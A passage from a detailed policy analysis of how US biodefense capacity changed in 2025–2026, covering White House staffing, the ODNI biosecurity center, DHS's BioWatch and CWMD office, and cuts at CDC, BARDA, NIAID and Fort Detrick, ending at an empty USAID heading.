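### Where the figure of 30 comes from

The best-known measure of the decline is the Post's statement that the White House had "as many as 30 people focused on biological security" by the end of Biden's term. That figure almost certainly includes people outside the NSC, because 30 people would have been about one in six of the NSC's 186 policy staff. They would also have outnumbered the Middle East directorate three to one, since Curlee reports that it had 10 officers before the 2025 cuts halved it.

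The figure of 30 makes more sense if it combines OPPR with the NSC's directorate. Published counts of OPPR's peak staff range from 15 to more than 20. That leaves at most 15 people for the rest of the White House, and fewer than 10 if the highest count is right. A directorate of around 10 would have been an ordinary size.

The remainder may include a few people from OSTP. The Post's sources said the team coordinated agencies and gave scientific guidance to top officials. The NSC and OPPR were responsible for coordination, but scientific guidance is OSTP's job at least as much as theirs. If the sources counted OSTP staff, the NSC's directorate was even smaller.

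The total could also depend on who was counted. Friedrichs held posts in both offices when OPPR opened, so adding the two staff lists could count him twice if he kept both posts. The figure may or may not include officials on detail and part-time consultants. The phrase "as many as" also makes the figure a maximum, but some later accounts dropped it, including the Jerusalem Post, which wrote "some 30 people."

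Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because the Post's three sources for the number, all former officials, spoke anonymously and the paper did not publish a breakdown by office. Readers cannot tell whether all three gave the same number or 30 was the highest of three estimates, or whether the sources were on the team. Two of the three had worked for both Biden and Trump, which makes a purely partisan motive less likely. The White House did not address the Post's questions about staffing, so it neither confirmed the figure nor offered another.

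OPPR was down to six people by the handover. If everyone in the other offices was still in place, Trump inherited between 16 and 21 specialists, and fewer if some had already left. The fall from 30 therefore reflects ordinary departures at the end of a presidency as well as later removals and a long failure to hire. The low point is better documented than the peak, since STAT, Think Global Health and the former NSC officials all described a nearly or completely empty directorate in the summer of 2025.

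### Was it a merger?

In the most sympathetic reading, Trump was combining two offices that should never have been separate. The Atlantic Council wrote that he had moved pandemic preparedness into the NSC, which already handled the rest of biodefense, and that keeping OPPR apart had divided the work. The idea predated the staff vacancies. CBS News reported in February 2025 that some Trump advisers had already suggested folding OPPR into the NSC.

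People who want much stronger biodefense can also have good reasons to favor merging the offices into one. If the cause of an outbreak is unclear, two offices can lose time deciding which is in charge, and the same few specialists are useful whatever the cause turns out to be. A plan republished by The Republic of Agora (2026) proposed a White House biopreparedness office inside the NSC, with authority to bring agencies' biodefense budgets together and a duty to review medical countermeasures every year.

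In Trump's first term, most of the health security staff stayed at the NSC after the 2018 merger. Tim Morrison, who ran the combined team, wrote that he inherited "a strong and skilled staff." He credits it with drafting the 2018 biodefense strategy and an order on modernizing flu vaccines, and with coordinating the American response to Ebola in Congo. Morrison was defending his own office, but it clearly had enough people to get work done.

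In 2025 the duties moved and most of the people left. Parker's directorate ended up with one part-time staff member, compared with a Biden-era total of about 30 people. A merger can reasonably save some jobs, since one office needs only one leader and fewer administrators, but that doesn't explain a cut this large.

The overall cut to the NSC's policy staff, about three-quarters, does not fully explain this either. The same cut to a directorate of 10 to 15 people would have left three or four, not counting anyone added to do OPPR's former work. These figures are rough because the directorate's original size is an estimate, but a moderate error would not close the gap.

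The Atlantic Council itself accepted that the cuts had left too few officials, and it urged Trump to put the national security adviser in charge of biodefense and give the NSC more staff for it. With those changes, its case for a merger would be strong. But by the time it published these recommendations in September 2026, the White House had revived OPPR as a separate office.

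## Intelligence and homeland security units for biological threats

The White House staff who coordinated biosecurity relied on other agencies to detect threats. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's spy agencies, tracked foreign weapons programs. The Department of Homeland Security ran air samplers in American cities and analyzed reports of unusual disease. The Post reported, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that reorganizations at both agencies broke up units that handled biological threats.

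The Post did not name those parts. Official records suggest they were ODNI's National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. In December 2025 Congress ordered the center closed, and in April 2026 it dismantled the office. Other officials formally took over nearly all of their duties, but more than a third of the Homeland Security office's staff were already gone before the handover.

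### What the intelligence center did

Congress set up the National Counterproliferation Center in 2005 to track the spread of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* (2022) describes it as the main organization managing the collection, analysis and distribution of intelligence on those weapons. In March 2022 Congress added "Biosecurity" to the center's name and put it in charge of coordinating all intelligence work on foreign biological threats. Its director became the Director of National Intelligence's chief adviser on those threats.

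The center mostly managed other agencies' work. For example, an informant might report that a foreign military laboratory had bought equipment for growing large amounts of bacteria. The laboratory could be making vaccines or weapons, and the agency that received the report might have no other evidence. The center's job was to get other agencies to look for evidence that would settle the question, such as satellite images or shipping records. It then had to combine their findings and make sure the result reached the officials who needed it. Its director could take an urgent finding straight to the Director of National Intelligence, who advises the president.

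Congress had already narrowed the center's role before Trump returned to office. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* show that in December 2024 Congress removed the word "analyzing" from one of the center's main duties, leaving the center to integrate intelligence that others had analyzed. The center would also oversee the distribution of intelligence instead of distributing it itself. Congress gave it the new job of improving the exchange of information with private companies on biotechnology and biological threats.

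### How ODNI and Congress closed it

Both Congress and the administration proposed moving the center. A bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), dated July 17, included a section to transfer it. A month later Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced ODNI 2.0, a reorganization that would cut ODNI by more than 40 percent by September 30 (Defense One, 2025). ODNI had nearly 1,850 employees at the time, according to NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff*.

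The plan dissolved the center and two others that covered foreign influence and cyber threats. Their functions went to ODNI's Mission Integration directorate and to the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts. The last day for employees losing their jobs would be September 23, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard approves plans to cut ODNI roles* reported that staff from the three centers would transfer elsewhere, so some of the center's staff probably kept working on the subject.

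ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gave two reasons for cutting back the biosecurity center. First, the National Intelligence Council already monitored intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which made the center redundant. Second, the center had gained its biosecurity role during the COVID-19 emergency, and acting on global health was "well outside of ODNI's core mission."

The redundancy argument has some merit, because the center's analysis could overlap with the council's and Congress had just reduced the center's analytical role. But monitoring intelligence is a different job from deciding what agencies should collect next. If the council took on only the monitoring, analysts could write a careful assessment of that foreign laboratory while nobody pressed for the satellite images.

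The argument about global health is weaker. Congress had made the center responsible for intelligence on foreign biological threats, which include both weapons programs and outbreaks. One of its duties did mention public health, but in 2024 Congress limited that duty to biosecurity and foreign biological threats.

ODNI expected to save about $29 million a year by "descoping" the center, more than from the other two centers combined. This suggests a real loss of capacity, since moving the same people to another office would save little, though some of the savings may have come from management and overhead. ODNI's fact sheet does not give the center's staff numbers or total budget, so it is unclear how much of the center ODNI cut.

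ODNI may have chosen the word "descoping" because the law still required the center to exist. Congress removed that requirement on December 18, 2025, and gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to terminate the center and its director's post. The law's table of contents also lists a plan for "optimized staffing" of ODNI (Congress, 2025).

Congress kept the central duty almost word for word. The Director of National Intelligence must now lead the integration of all intelligence work on biosecurity and foreign biological threats, according to the U.S. Code, but Congress deleted the requirement for a "primary organization" to do it. Legally, this was mostly a transfer, but the intelligence agencies lost an official whose main job was to follow these weapons and threats. The Director is also responsible for issues ranging from terrorism to leaks, so the work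 presumably falls to subordinates who may have several other subjects to cover.

### Homeland Security's office and BioWatch

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office began in fiscal year 2019 and took over an older office that detected nuclear material. Its mission was to plan for, detect and protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials that someone might bring into the country or use there. Much of its budget went to radiation detectors and other equipment. Its two main biological programs were BioWatch and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center.

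BioWatch samples the air in more than 30 metropolitan areas for a short list of organisms that terrorists might release. The federal government manages the program and local agencies operate it. According to DHS's funding notice *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, portable units draw air through filters for 24 hours, and workers then take the filters to a local laboratory for PCR testing. PCR copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. It is sensitive, but it finds only the organisms that the laboratory has chosen to look for.

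After a first positive test, and before any public alarm, the laboratory runs more PCR tests for other stretches of the same organism's DNA. If those agree, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result." Local and federal officials then decide whether they are dealing with an attack. They need other evidence, such as more samples or sick patients, because some of the bacteria on the list also live in soil and animals, and PCR can't show whether an organism was alive. Because of the daily filter change and the laboratory work, a warning may come more than a day after a release.

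GAO auditors reported in 2015 that Homeland Security lacked reliable information about BioWatch's ability to detect an attack. The system had been operating for 12 years, but the department still had no technical performance requirements for it. The auditors advised against upgrades until the department knew what the existing equipment could do. By 2015, BioWatch had produced more than 100 actionable results, none of them from an attack.

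Those results are not strong evidence that BioWatch would miss a real attack, since no known attack occurred. But local officials who have seen repeated harmless detections may be slower to act on the next one. The department justifies the program by the cost of a late response. Its funding notice cites a 1997 CDC model that estimated the damage from an attack at between $478 million and $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed. Given those costs, even an imperfect detector could be worth the money if it detected the release and brought treatment forward by a day.

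### The National Biosurveillance Integration Center

The National Biosurveillance Integration Center gathered reports of disease in people, animals and plants from other agencies and public sources, and looked for connections that a single agency might miss. For example, reports of a cluster of sick farm workers and a rise in cattle deaths might reach two different departments in the same week. The center could combine them in one report, but it had no samplers of its own and no laboratory test to confirm a suspicion, so it depended on the health and agriculture departments to investigate.

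GAO also reviewed this center in 2015. It found that the center had trouble getting data from its partner agencies and that several partners found little new in its reports. GAO's options included closing the center. Its closure would therefore not necessarily have been a serious loss, although an administration worried about slow warnings would also have had good reason to fix it.

In 2019, during Trump's first term, leaders of both parties on the homeland security committees wrote to the department after the Los Angeles Times reported that the department had dismantled or cut back several programs against terrorism. The newspaper had interviewed more than 30 current and former employees and contractors. The lawmakers feared that the parent office "may be struggling with its mission," according to HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS*.

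### How Congress divided the office

Early in Trump's second term, the department and Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, seemed ready to close the office. Talking Points Memo's *A Bit of Hesitation* attributed the plan to a quirk in the office's legislative history, not to a judgment of its work. An opinion piece in The Hill argued that World Cup host cities would struggle to replace the office's equipment and expertise in time, and noted that the office took less than 1 percent of the department's budget.

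The administration then asked Congress, for fiscal year 2026 and again for 2027, to eliminate the office and distribute its programs across the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The analysis describes where each program would go but reports no finding that the programs had failed. The administration's public case was therefore about organization, and it was less developed than ODNI's.

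Congress agreed to the break-up in the homeland security spending law of April 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* lists what went where:

| Function | New home | Funding for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Support Program, which very likely pays for BioWatch | Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | $83.7 million |
| National Biosurveillance Integration Center | Office of the Secretary | $24.0 million |
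| Risk assessment and planning of detection systems | Office of the Secretary | $33.2 million |
| Research, technical forensics and new detectors | Science and Technology Directorate | $54.4 million |
| Training, exercises and general support | FEMA | $98.6 million |
| Radiation and portable detectors, and the Securing the Cities program | FEMA, Customs and Border Protection and three other agencies | $81.2 million |

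These sums total about $375 million, 8 percent less than the $409 million the office received in 2025. The two plainly biological programs made up less than a third of the $375 million. The Post's description of the office as responsible for biological threats is accurate but incomplete, because most of the money that moved was for other work or shared support.

Some of the transfers make sense. Patrick Coyle, who writes a specialist blog on chemical security, thought it sensible to give Customs and Border Protection the radiation portal equipment and its staff, and pointed out that FEMA already runs much of the department's training. But Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, warned that the work would lose influence. An assistant secretary had led the old office, but Congress replaced that post with a coordinator from the senior civil service, who has to persuade the heads of much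 larger agencies to keep funding these programs.

Congress told the homeland security secretary to explain within 90 days how the department would prevent any "degradation" of the office's former functions. The deadline fell at the end of July 2026.

### What moved and what was lost

Staff departures are better evidence of loss than the new organizational chart. The office had 223 employees in September 2024, 200 a year later and 137 by the end of March 2026, a fall of 39 percent in 18 months, all before Congress passed the law that divided the office. Homeland Security as a whole ended that period with almost the same number of employees, because growth in immigration enforcement offset cuts elsewhere.

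The figures don't show how many of the 86 lost jobs involved biology, or how many people resigned because they expected the office to close. The agencies that took over the office's programs inherited a smaller staff than it had at the start of Trump's term. Among those agencies, the Science and Technology Directorate, which received the research programs, lost a quarter of its own employees over the same 18 months, and FEMA lost 13 percent.

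BioWatch itself kept running. In April 2026 the department offered local agencies in 17 areas, including Houston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, up to $10 million to collect samples from May through July. The funding may have been meant to last only until FEMA took over, but three months is a short period for a local health department that has to hire and train people to change filters every day.

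The National Biosurveillance Integration Center also survived the transfer, with $24 million and a place in the secretary's office. The administration's 2027 budget would move it again, to a new office at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, along with most of the old office's planning, research and operations. That plan would keep the biological work in one place, which seems better than the division Congress chose. But the agency specializes in computer networks and physical infrastructure, and has lost a third of its staff since 2024.

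The administration sent that budget to Congress 27 days before the 2026 law passed, so it was not a response to the new arrangement. If Congress still accepts it, the same programs will have moved twice in about two years.

"Broken up" is therefore a fair description of both reorganizations, and almost literally true at Homeland Security. This does not mean the government had stopped sampling city air or gathering intelligence on foreign weapons programs. Congress assigned responsibility for both jobs and funded the work at Homeland Security.

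### New detection methods in September 2026

Five months after Congress divided the office, Homeland Security officials described biological detection as a growing priority. Julie Brewer, the second-ranking official in the Science and Technology Directorate, told a Washington forum on September 22 that the department would be "making large investments in this space" and was working on a plan with Congress, the White House and other agencies. Biological detection was now one of the directorate's top three priorities, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*.

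Brewer said the directorate would hire people to run the effort and might add test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. At the time, it tested new detectors mainly in New York, where boxes in the subway each held about 16 technologies. Its chief scientist, Samuel Howerton, said he regularly thought about a malicious person or a careless scientist releasing a pathogen. David Alexander, an adviser, cautioned that no single technology would solve the problem.

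That month the department had opened the *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge*, a competition for AI programs that find known, new and unknown threats in metagenomic data, which come from sequencing all the genetic material in a sample at once. Such programs could eventually detect threats that BioWatch can't. PCR tests only for particular organisms, whereas a program using metagenomic data could in principle flag a pathogen that nobody had seen before, including one designed on a computer.

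The department gave its reason for the change when it named eight finalists in November. It said traditional detection methods "are not sufficient" if people can engineer threats on a computer, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). The finalists included teams from Rice University, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Los Angeles.

The reasoning is sound, but such a system would make alarms harder to confirm. City air and water are full of harmless microbes, many of them uncatalogued, so a program that searches for anything suspicious could produce far more doubtful results than BioWatch does. Laboratories would also need a second test for an organism they had never seen. GAO's earlier question about how often BioWatch would detect a real attack also applies to the new software.

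The competition's prizes were small, totaling just under $1 million, or about 1 percent of what Congress gave the Biological Support Program for the year. The administration's April budget request for the directorate was slightly lower than its request a year earlier. That request could not have included the large investments promised in September, so the next one will be a better test of whether they are real.

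Experts outside the administration want a similar change in technology but a much larger system. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposed a national monitoring network that would combine metagenomic sequencing with wastewater testing, and a multi-year trust fund to pay for it. Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser, so she has some stake in the criticism of Trump's cuts, but BioWatch's three-month grants make the case for steady funding hard to dispute.

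Her team also wants the government to turn FELIX, an intelligence research program for detecting signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service. That would help investigators determine whether an outbreak was natural, which neither BioWatch nor a metagenomic alarm can show alone. It would also fit Gabbard's 2025 instruction that ODNI's research agency should work on near-term problems instead of long-term ideas that might never be relevant to intelligence work.

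## Health agencies and overseas programs

Early detection does little good unless someone can treat the sick, find the people they have infected and produce a vaccine or drug. HHS is mainly responsible for this work in the United States. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) handled much of it abroad until the administration closed the agency in July 2025.

HHS announced many more cuts to outbreak defense than it carried out. It withdrew hundreds of layoff notices within days, courts and Congress blocked others, and its plan to put its emergency agency under the CDC stalled. The lasting losses came mainly from canceled vaccine contracts, the end of overseas programs and a steady fall in the CDC's staff.

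### The health department's emergency agency

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) handles HHS's part in emergencies, from hurricanes to biological attacks. Its operations center watches for outbreaks and alerts the rest of the department, and its medical teams go to disaster areas. It also manages the Strategic National Stockpile and supports hospitals that treat patients with diseases such as Ebola.

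ASPR's countermeasure arm, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests that would otherwise have few buyers. Smallpox no longer infects anyone, for example, so a company can't expect to earn back the cost of developing a smallpox drug unless a government promises to buy it.

In March 2025 HHS proposed folding ASPR into the CDC as part of a wider reorganization (Grantmakers In Health, *HHS Reorganization and Reductions*, 2025). The idea had some logic, since the CDC was supposed to concentrate on infectious disease and had run the stockpile until 2018. But much of ASPR's work is unrelated to infection, and its head would no longer have reported directly to the health secretary. NOTUS's *A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response* quoted a former official who feared the country would "get left in the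 dust" in preparing for disasters.

HHS never completed the merger. By September 2025 it had carried out little of the reorganization, according to Grantmakers In Health, and Senate appropriators had approved a spending bill that left ASPR where it was. A shutdown plan that HHS last reviewed in January 2026 still treated ASPR as a separate agency, and its percentages imply a staff of just over 900. In October 2026 ASPR was recruiting outside experts for its National Biodefense Science Board, according to its *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026).

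ASPR also went without a Senate-confirmed leader. The Senate health committee approved Sean Kaufman for the post in July 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward*. The agency's October announcement still listed him as principal deputy, so the full Senate had probably not voted by then.

HHS threatened ASPR's biodefense work more directly on October 10, 2025, when it sent layoff notices during a government shutdown. The notices went to dozens of people who worked on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to HealthDay's *700+ CDC Layoffs Reversed Amid Backlash Over Cuts to Disease Response Teams* (2025), which drew on Washington Post reporting. Some had top-secret clearances and worked with intelligence agencies on pandemics and weaponized pathogens. Others coordinated biodefense drills or monitored outbreak data for the HHS operations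 center.

A few dozen people are a small share of ASPR, but those with security clearances would be hard to replace. If an intelligence agency learns that another country is working on a particular toxin, BARDA can respond only if someone is cleared to read the intelligence and knows which antidotes are already in development.

A federal judge temporarily halted the shutdown layoffs within days, according to Scientific American's *CDC Cuts Threaten Public Health Nationwide, Fired Employees Say*. On November 12, the law that ended the shutdown canceled layoffs that agencies had begun since October 1 and barred new ones until January 30, 2026. ASPR's analysts therefore had a right to return. HHS would not discuss individual offices, so it is hard to know how many did, and a month of uncertainty gives people with rare skills and security clearances a good reason to look for other work.

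### The mRNA vaccine projects

On August 5, 2025, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its work on messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines. These vaccines carry instructions that lead the body to make a fragment of a virus, which trains the immune system. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. described the decision as "terminating 22 mRNA vaccine development investments." It affected projects worth nearly $500 million and remained in effect.

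The department's own list is more mixed than that:

- BARDA ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech.
- It removed the mRNA work from contracts with Luminary Labs, ModeX and Seqirus, which otherwise continued.
- It rejected or canceled proposals that had not yet become contracts, including some from Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur.
- It restructured joint projects with the Defense Department that involved AstraZeneca, Moderna and others.
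- It let a few contracts in their final stage, such as Arcturus's, run to the end.

Some of the 22 "terminated" projects had never started, and others survived in part. HHS did not announce how much money it would save, and it planned to spend the money on other kinds of vaccine. Its other mRNA projects could continue, according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). In May, HHS had already revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. That contract was worth more than all 22 projects together.

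Kennedy's scientific reason was that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu." This has some basis, because protection against catching COVID-19 fades within months and the virus keeps changing. But the vaccines protect much better against severe illness and death, and preventing those matters most in a pandemic.

The argument also leaves out speed, the main reason a biodefense agency would want mRNA technology. A manufacturer can start designing an mRNA vaccine as soon as it has a pathogen's genetic sequence, and can use much the same equipment for each new vaccine. HHS named whole-virus vaccines as one of its alternatives. These have a long safety record and expose the immune system to more of the virus, so they may well hold up better against new variants. But manufacturers must first grow large amounts of the virus, which takes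 time and can be dangerous. A cautious government would probably pay for both, but BARDA said it would start no new mRNA projects.

### Firings and rehirings at the CDC

The CDC's best-known outbreak unit is the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a two-year fellowship whose "disease detectives" travel to outbreaks to find out what is spreading and how. HHS threatened to cut the service twice in 2025 but backed off both times.

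In February 2025, when the administration fired recently hired workers across the government, the CDC's leaders told its disease detectives that they would lose their jobs. The notices had not arrived by February 18, according to ABC News' *Here's the Extent of the Fallout From Trump's HHS Purge* (2025). But the CDC fired all the fellows in its Laboratory Leadership Service. The CDC had created the program about a decade earlier, after a series of laboratory failures, to improve testing and safety in its own and states' laboratories.

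One fired fellow had been helping Florida prepare for a summer when it might have to test thousands of samples. A communications pause that began when Trump took office had already stopped the fellow from sharing the plans with the state, according to NPR's *Upheaval and firings at CDC raise fears about disease outbreak response*. The same firings cut staff at the port health stations, which screen travelers for dangerous diseases at airports and land borders. Three of the 20 stations had no CDC staff left.

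A much larger round followed in April, when HHS dismissed 2,400 CDC employees but spared the disease detectives. In June, according to CIDRAP's *CDC reinstates hundreds of workers*, it reinstated about a fifth of those dismissed, including some from the Global Health Center, which works with other countries on outbreaks. A federal judge in California blocked mass layoffs at HHS until the Supreme Court lifted that order on July 8, and the department completed many of the layoffs on July 14. A separate order from Rhode Island continued to protect several CDC centers, but they dealt mostly with subjects such as smoking, workplace safety and birth defects.

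The October 2025 layoffs reached much further into outbreak defense. About 1,300 CDC employees received notices on a Friday night. Goodman, in *‘The damage is beyond repair’*, reported that they included:

- 40 disease detectives in their second year of training
- at least 30 staff who ran the detectives' program
- outbreak forecasters, who estimate how far and how fast a disease will spread
- more than 130 people in the office that coordinates the CDC's work on vaccines and respiratory disease

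HHS began reversing the layoffs over the weekend, withdrawing about 700 notices, including those sent to the disease detectives, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). Staff working on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, staff in the Global Health Center director's office and many of the laboratory fellows also got their jobs back, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Confusion Reigns at CDC Over Layoffs, Rehirings of Experts*. HHS had already fired fellows from the laboratory program in February, but the program evidently had fellows again by the time of these layoffs.

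An anonymous federal health official blamed the mistaken notices on a glitch. Gregg Gonsalves, an epidemiologist at Yale, asked whether HHS officials really hadn't known that they "were firing the people tracking Ebola." A glitch is possible, but it would have had to affect more than half the notices. It is about as likely that the officials who drew up the list didn't know what some of these offices did. About 600 layoffs remained, according to Axios' *CDC purge hits 600 workers in key offices despite reversals* (2025). Most of the offices named in reports of those cuts, such as the ones for health statistics and injury prevention, were not biosecurity units. The forecasters' job status was unclear until the November law canceled the remaining layoffs.

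Reversing the layoffs did not return the CDC to its earlier size. Debra Houry, its former chief science officer, told Goodman that the agency had 13,674 employees in January 2025 and about 11,400 before the October notices. By February 2026 its workforce was 26.7 percent smaller than in September 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*. If the September 2024 workforce was close to Houry's January 2025 figure, about 10,000 people remained, roughly as many as if HHS had carried out all the October cuts. A year of dismissals and reversals must have encouraged many employees to leave on their own.

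HHS defended the October cuts as a return to staffing closer to that of the end of Trump's first term. This defense makes little sense for the CDC, which had about 13,000 employees in 2020 by the department's own figures and had already fallen well below that number before the October notices went out.

These totals cover the whole CDC, including work on cancer and smoking, so they don't measure how much outbreak capacity it lost. But the laboratory that identifies outbreaks caused by parasites lost nine of its 11 staff in 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The number of career executives, who usually know how to run a response, fell by 43 percent between December 2024 and February 2026.

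### The infectious disease institute drops biodefense as an aim

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) is the NIH institute that funds most of the agency's research on dangerous pathogens. Its biggest change came in January 2026, when its acting director, Jeffery Taubenberger, and NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced with a colleague that biodefense would no longer be one of the institute's main aims.

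Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases*, explain that for 25 years the institute had divided its work into HIV, biodefense and pandemic preparedness, and everything else. They would replace these categories with two aims: to study the infectious diseases that do the most harm to Americans now, including HIV, and to study the immune system, allergies and autoimmune disease.

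They argue against the old arrangement on the grounds that NIAID's preparedness work neither prevented the COVID-19 pandemic nor spared Americans some of the developed world's highest excess mortality, and that nobody can accurately predict the next pandemic. They add that common infections kill or sicken tens of thousands of Americans a year, and that allergic and autoimmune disorders are increasing. They conclude that the best preparation is to get better at treating the infections patients already have, for example by improving flu vaccines that often work poorly.

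On drug resistance, the paper cites NIH research that links 94 percent of deaths from serious infections to organisms that existing drugs can kill in a laboratory dish. These patients die because of their own bodies' response or because doctors diagnose them too late. The paper therefore calls for more research on treatments that act on the patient rather than the microbe.

Such treatments could be very useful against a new pathogen because doctors might be able to use them before anyone had studied it. Better flu vaccines would also help in a flu pandemic, and a hospital that treats ordinary pneumonia well will be better at treating an unusual one. To that extent, the new plan would contribute to biodefense even if it isn't called that.

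The argument from COVID-19 is much weaker. Its authors themselves stress that NIAID's job is to produce evidence, not to set policy, and the number of Americans who died depended heavily on policy, vaccine uptake and people's prior health. National mortality is therefore a poor way to judge a research institute. NIAID's earlier research also contributed to one of the clearest successes of the pandemic. Its scientists had studied the spike proteins of related coronaviruses for years, and they helped Moderna design a vaccine within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence.

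The commentary also has no separate argument about deliberate attacks, and this seems to me its largest gap.

Few Americans ever get anthrax, smallpox or Ebola, so research on the most common infections will do little to produce treatments for these diseases. Drug companies also have no market for such treatments. This was the main reason NIAID got a biodefense program after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

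### The wider quarrel over preparing for pandemics

Bhattacharya and his deputy, Matthew Memoli, attacked traditional preparedness more broadly in a City Journal essay. They argued that researchers guess which viruses might cause a pandemic and develop expensive countermeasures that are unlikely to work when a different virus arrives. Stockpiling these countermeasures, they wrote, gives "a false sense of security." They also accused scientists who make their living from this research of exaggerating threats and playing down the danger of laboratory accidents.

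The warning about guessing wrong is reasonable, since a vaccine for one virus may be useless against a related one. The charge of self-interest applies to almost any field that depends on public money, and it isn't evidence of whether the research is good.

The virologist Angela Rasmussen and the physician who writes the newsletter Inside Medicine replied in *A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed against pandemic preparedness*, which calls the essay's approach "head-in-the-sand." It also attacks Bhattacharya's part in the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 proposal to let COVID-19 spread among people at lower risk. His role may be a reason to distrust his judgment, but it doesn't answer the point about stockpiles.

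A better reply is that a fast, flexible kind of vaccine is more useful if, as NIAID's leaders say, nobody can predict the next pandemic. Writing in TribLive, James Alwine and a co-author named Jacobs point to the many viruses in bats, rodents and birds that could infect people, and argue that they are emerging more often as the climate changes and people move into animals' habitats. Taken alone, this could support either side, because having more candidates makes it harder to pick the right one, but it does favor technology that can adapt quickly to whatever appears. HHS had just stopped BARDA's work on its fastest kind of vaccine.

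Infection Control Today's *US Biodefense Policy Under Scrutiny* (2026) raises another inconsistency, that the administration promotes the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory yet was weakening defenses against such an event. Officials could answer that they wanted to prevent laboratory leaks by restricting risky research, as the commentary promises, but restrictions on American laboratories can't prevent an accident or an attack that starts in another country.

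### What changed at NIAID in practice

NIH told staff to remove "biodefense" and pandemic preparedness from the website of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), according to Nature reporting cited by Infection Control Today. About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget, or some $2.2 billion, paid for projects on biodefense and emerging diseases. The change in priorities puts that funding at risk but does not by itself cut it or end any research.

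In a March 2026 letter, Maryland's two senators and a House member wrote that NIAID had lost more grant funding than any other part of NIH (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). They did not report biodefense grants separately.

Another plan, which emerged in September 2026, would send NIAID money to the Defense Department's biodefense programs for ten years. This does not fit well with the idea that NIAID was abandoning biodefense. Representative Rosa DeLauro discovered the plan in a draft agreement, and CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* reported that the two sides had yet to complete it. DeLauro suspected that the Pentagon wanted help paying for the war with Iran. Bhattacharya replied that NIAID would lead the work and that all of it would serve public health.

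If Bhattacharya is right, some of the research that NIAID had demoted could continue with military partners, but it would probably change. The armed forces mostly need to protect healthy young adults, who can take a vaccine before they deploy. A civilian program also has to protect children, pregnant women and the very old, usually after an outbreak has begun.

### The laboratory at Fort Detrick

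NIAID's Integrated Research Facility is on an Army base in Frederick, Maryland. The institute set it up to study new, emerging and "deliberately released biological threats," according to NIAID's *Strategic Plan 2024–2027*. It works at Biosafety Level 4, the highest level of containment, which Gizmodo reported that about a dozen laboratories in North America can provide. It is also one of the few places in the world that can take medical scans of infected animals at that level, which lets researchers track Ebola through the organs of a living animal and see when a drug starts to work.

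HHS stopped the laboratory's research at 5 p.m. on April 29, 2025. *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025) reports that an official cited repeated safety incidents. The worst was in March. According to The Blaze's *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute*, Bhattacharya said that a contractor had put others at risk over a personal dispute, and an HHS official told Fox News that the contractor had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment.

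That account comes from officials defending their own decision, and the Maryland lawmakers were still asking in March 2026 what the FBI's investigation had found. If the account is true, HHS was right to stop work, because a hole in a protective suit could expose its wearer to a virus with no treatment, and managers would need to know how the contractor had been able to do it.

It is less clear why the interruption lasted so long. The laboratory had 168 staff before the pause, and HHS reportedly put some of the laboratory's federal employees on leave. NIAID later moved the laboratory from its clinical research division to its in-house research division. In their letter, the lawmakers treated the pause as over but asked when it ended and how much work had resumed. Local radio station WFMD described the laboratory that month as largely inactive, nearly 11 months after the pause began.

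Dealing with one person's sabotage does not normally take that long. NIAID may have found deeper safety problems, or its new leaders may have had little interest in reopening a biodefense laboratory quickly. The second explanation fits their stated priorities, but the letter contains no evidence that they kept the laboratory idle on purpose.

### Outbreak work at USAID

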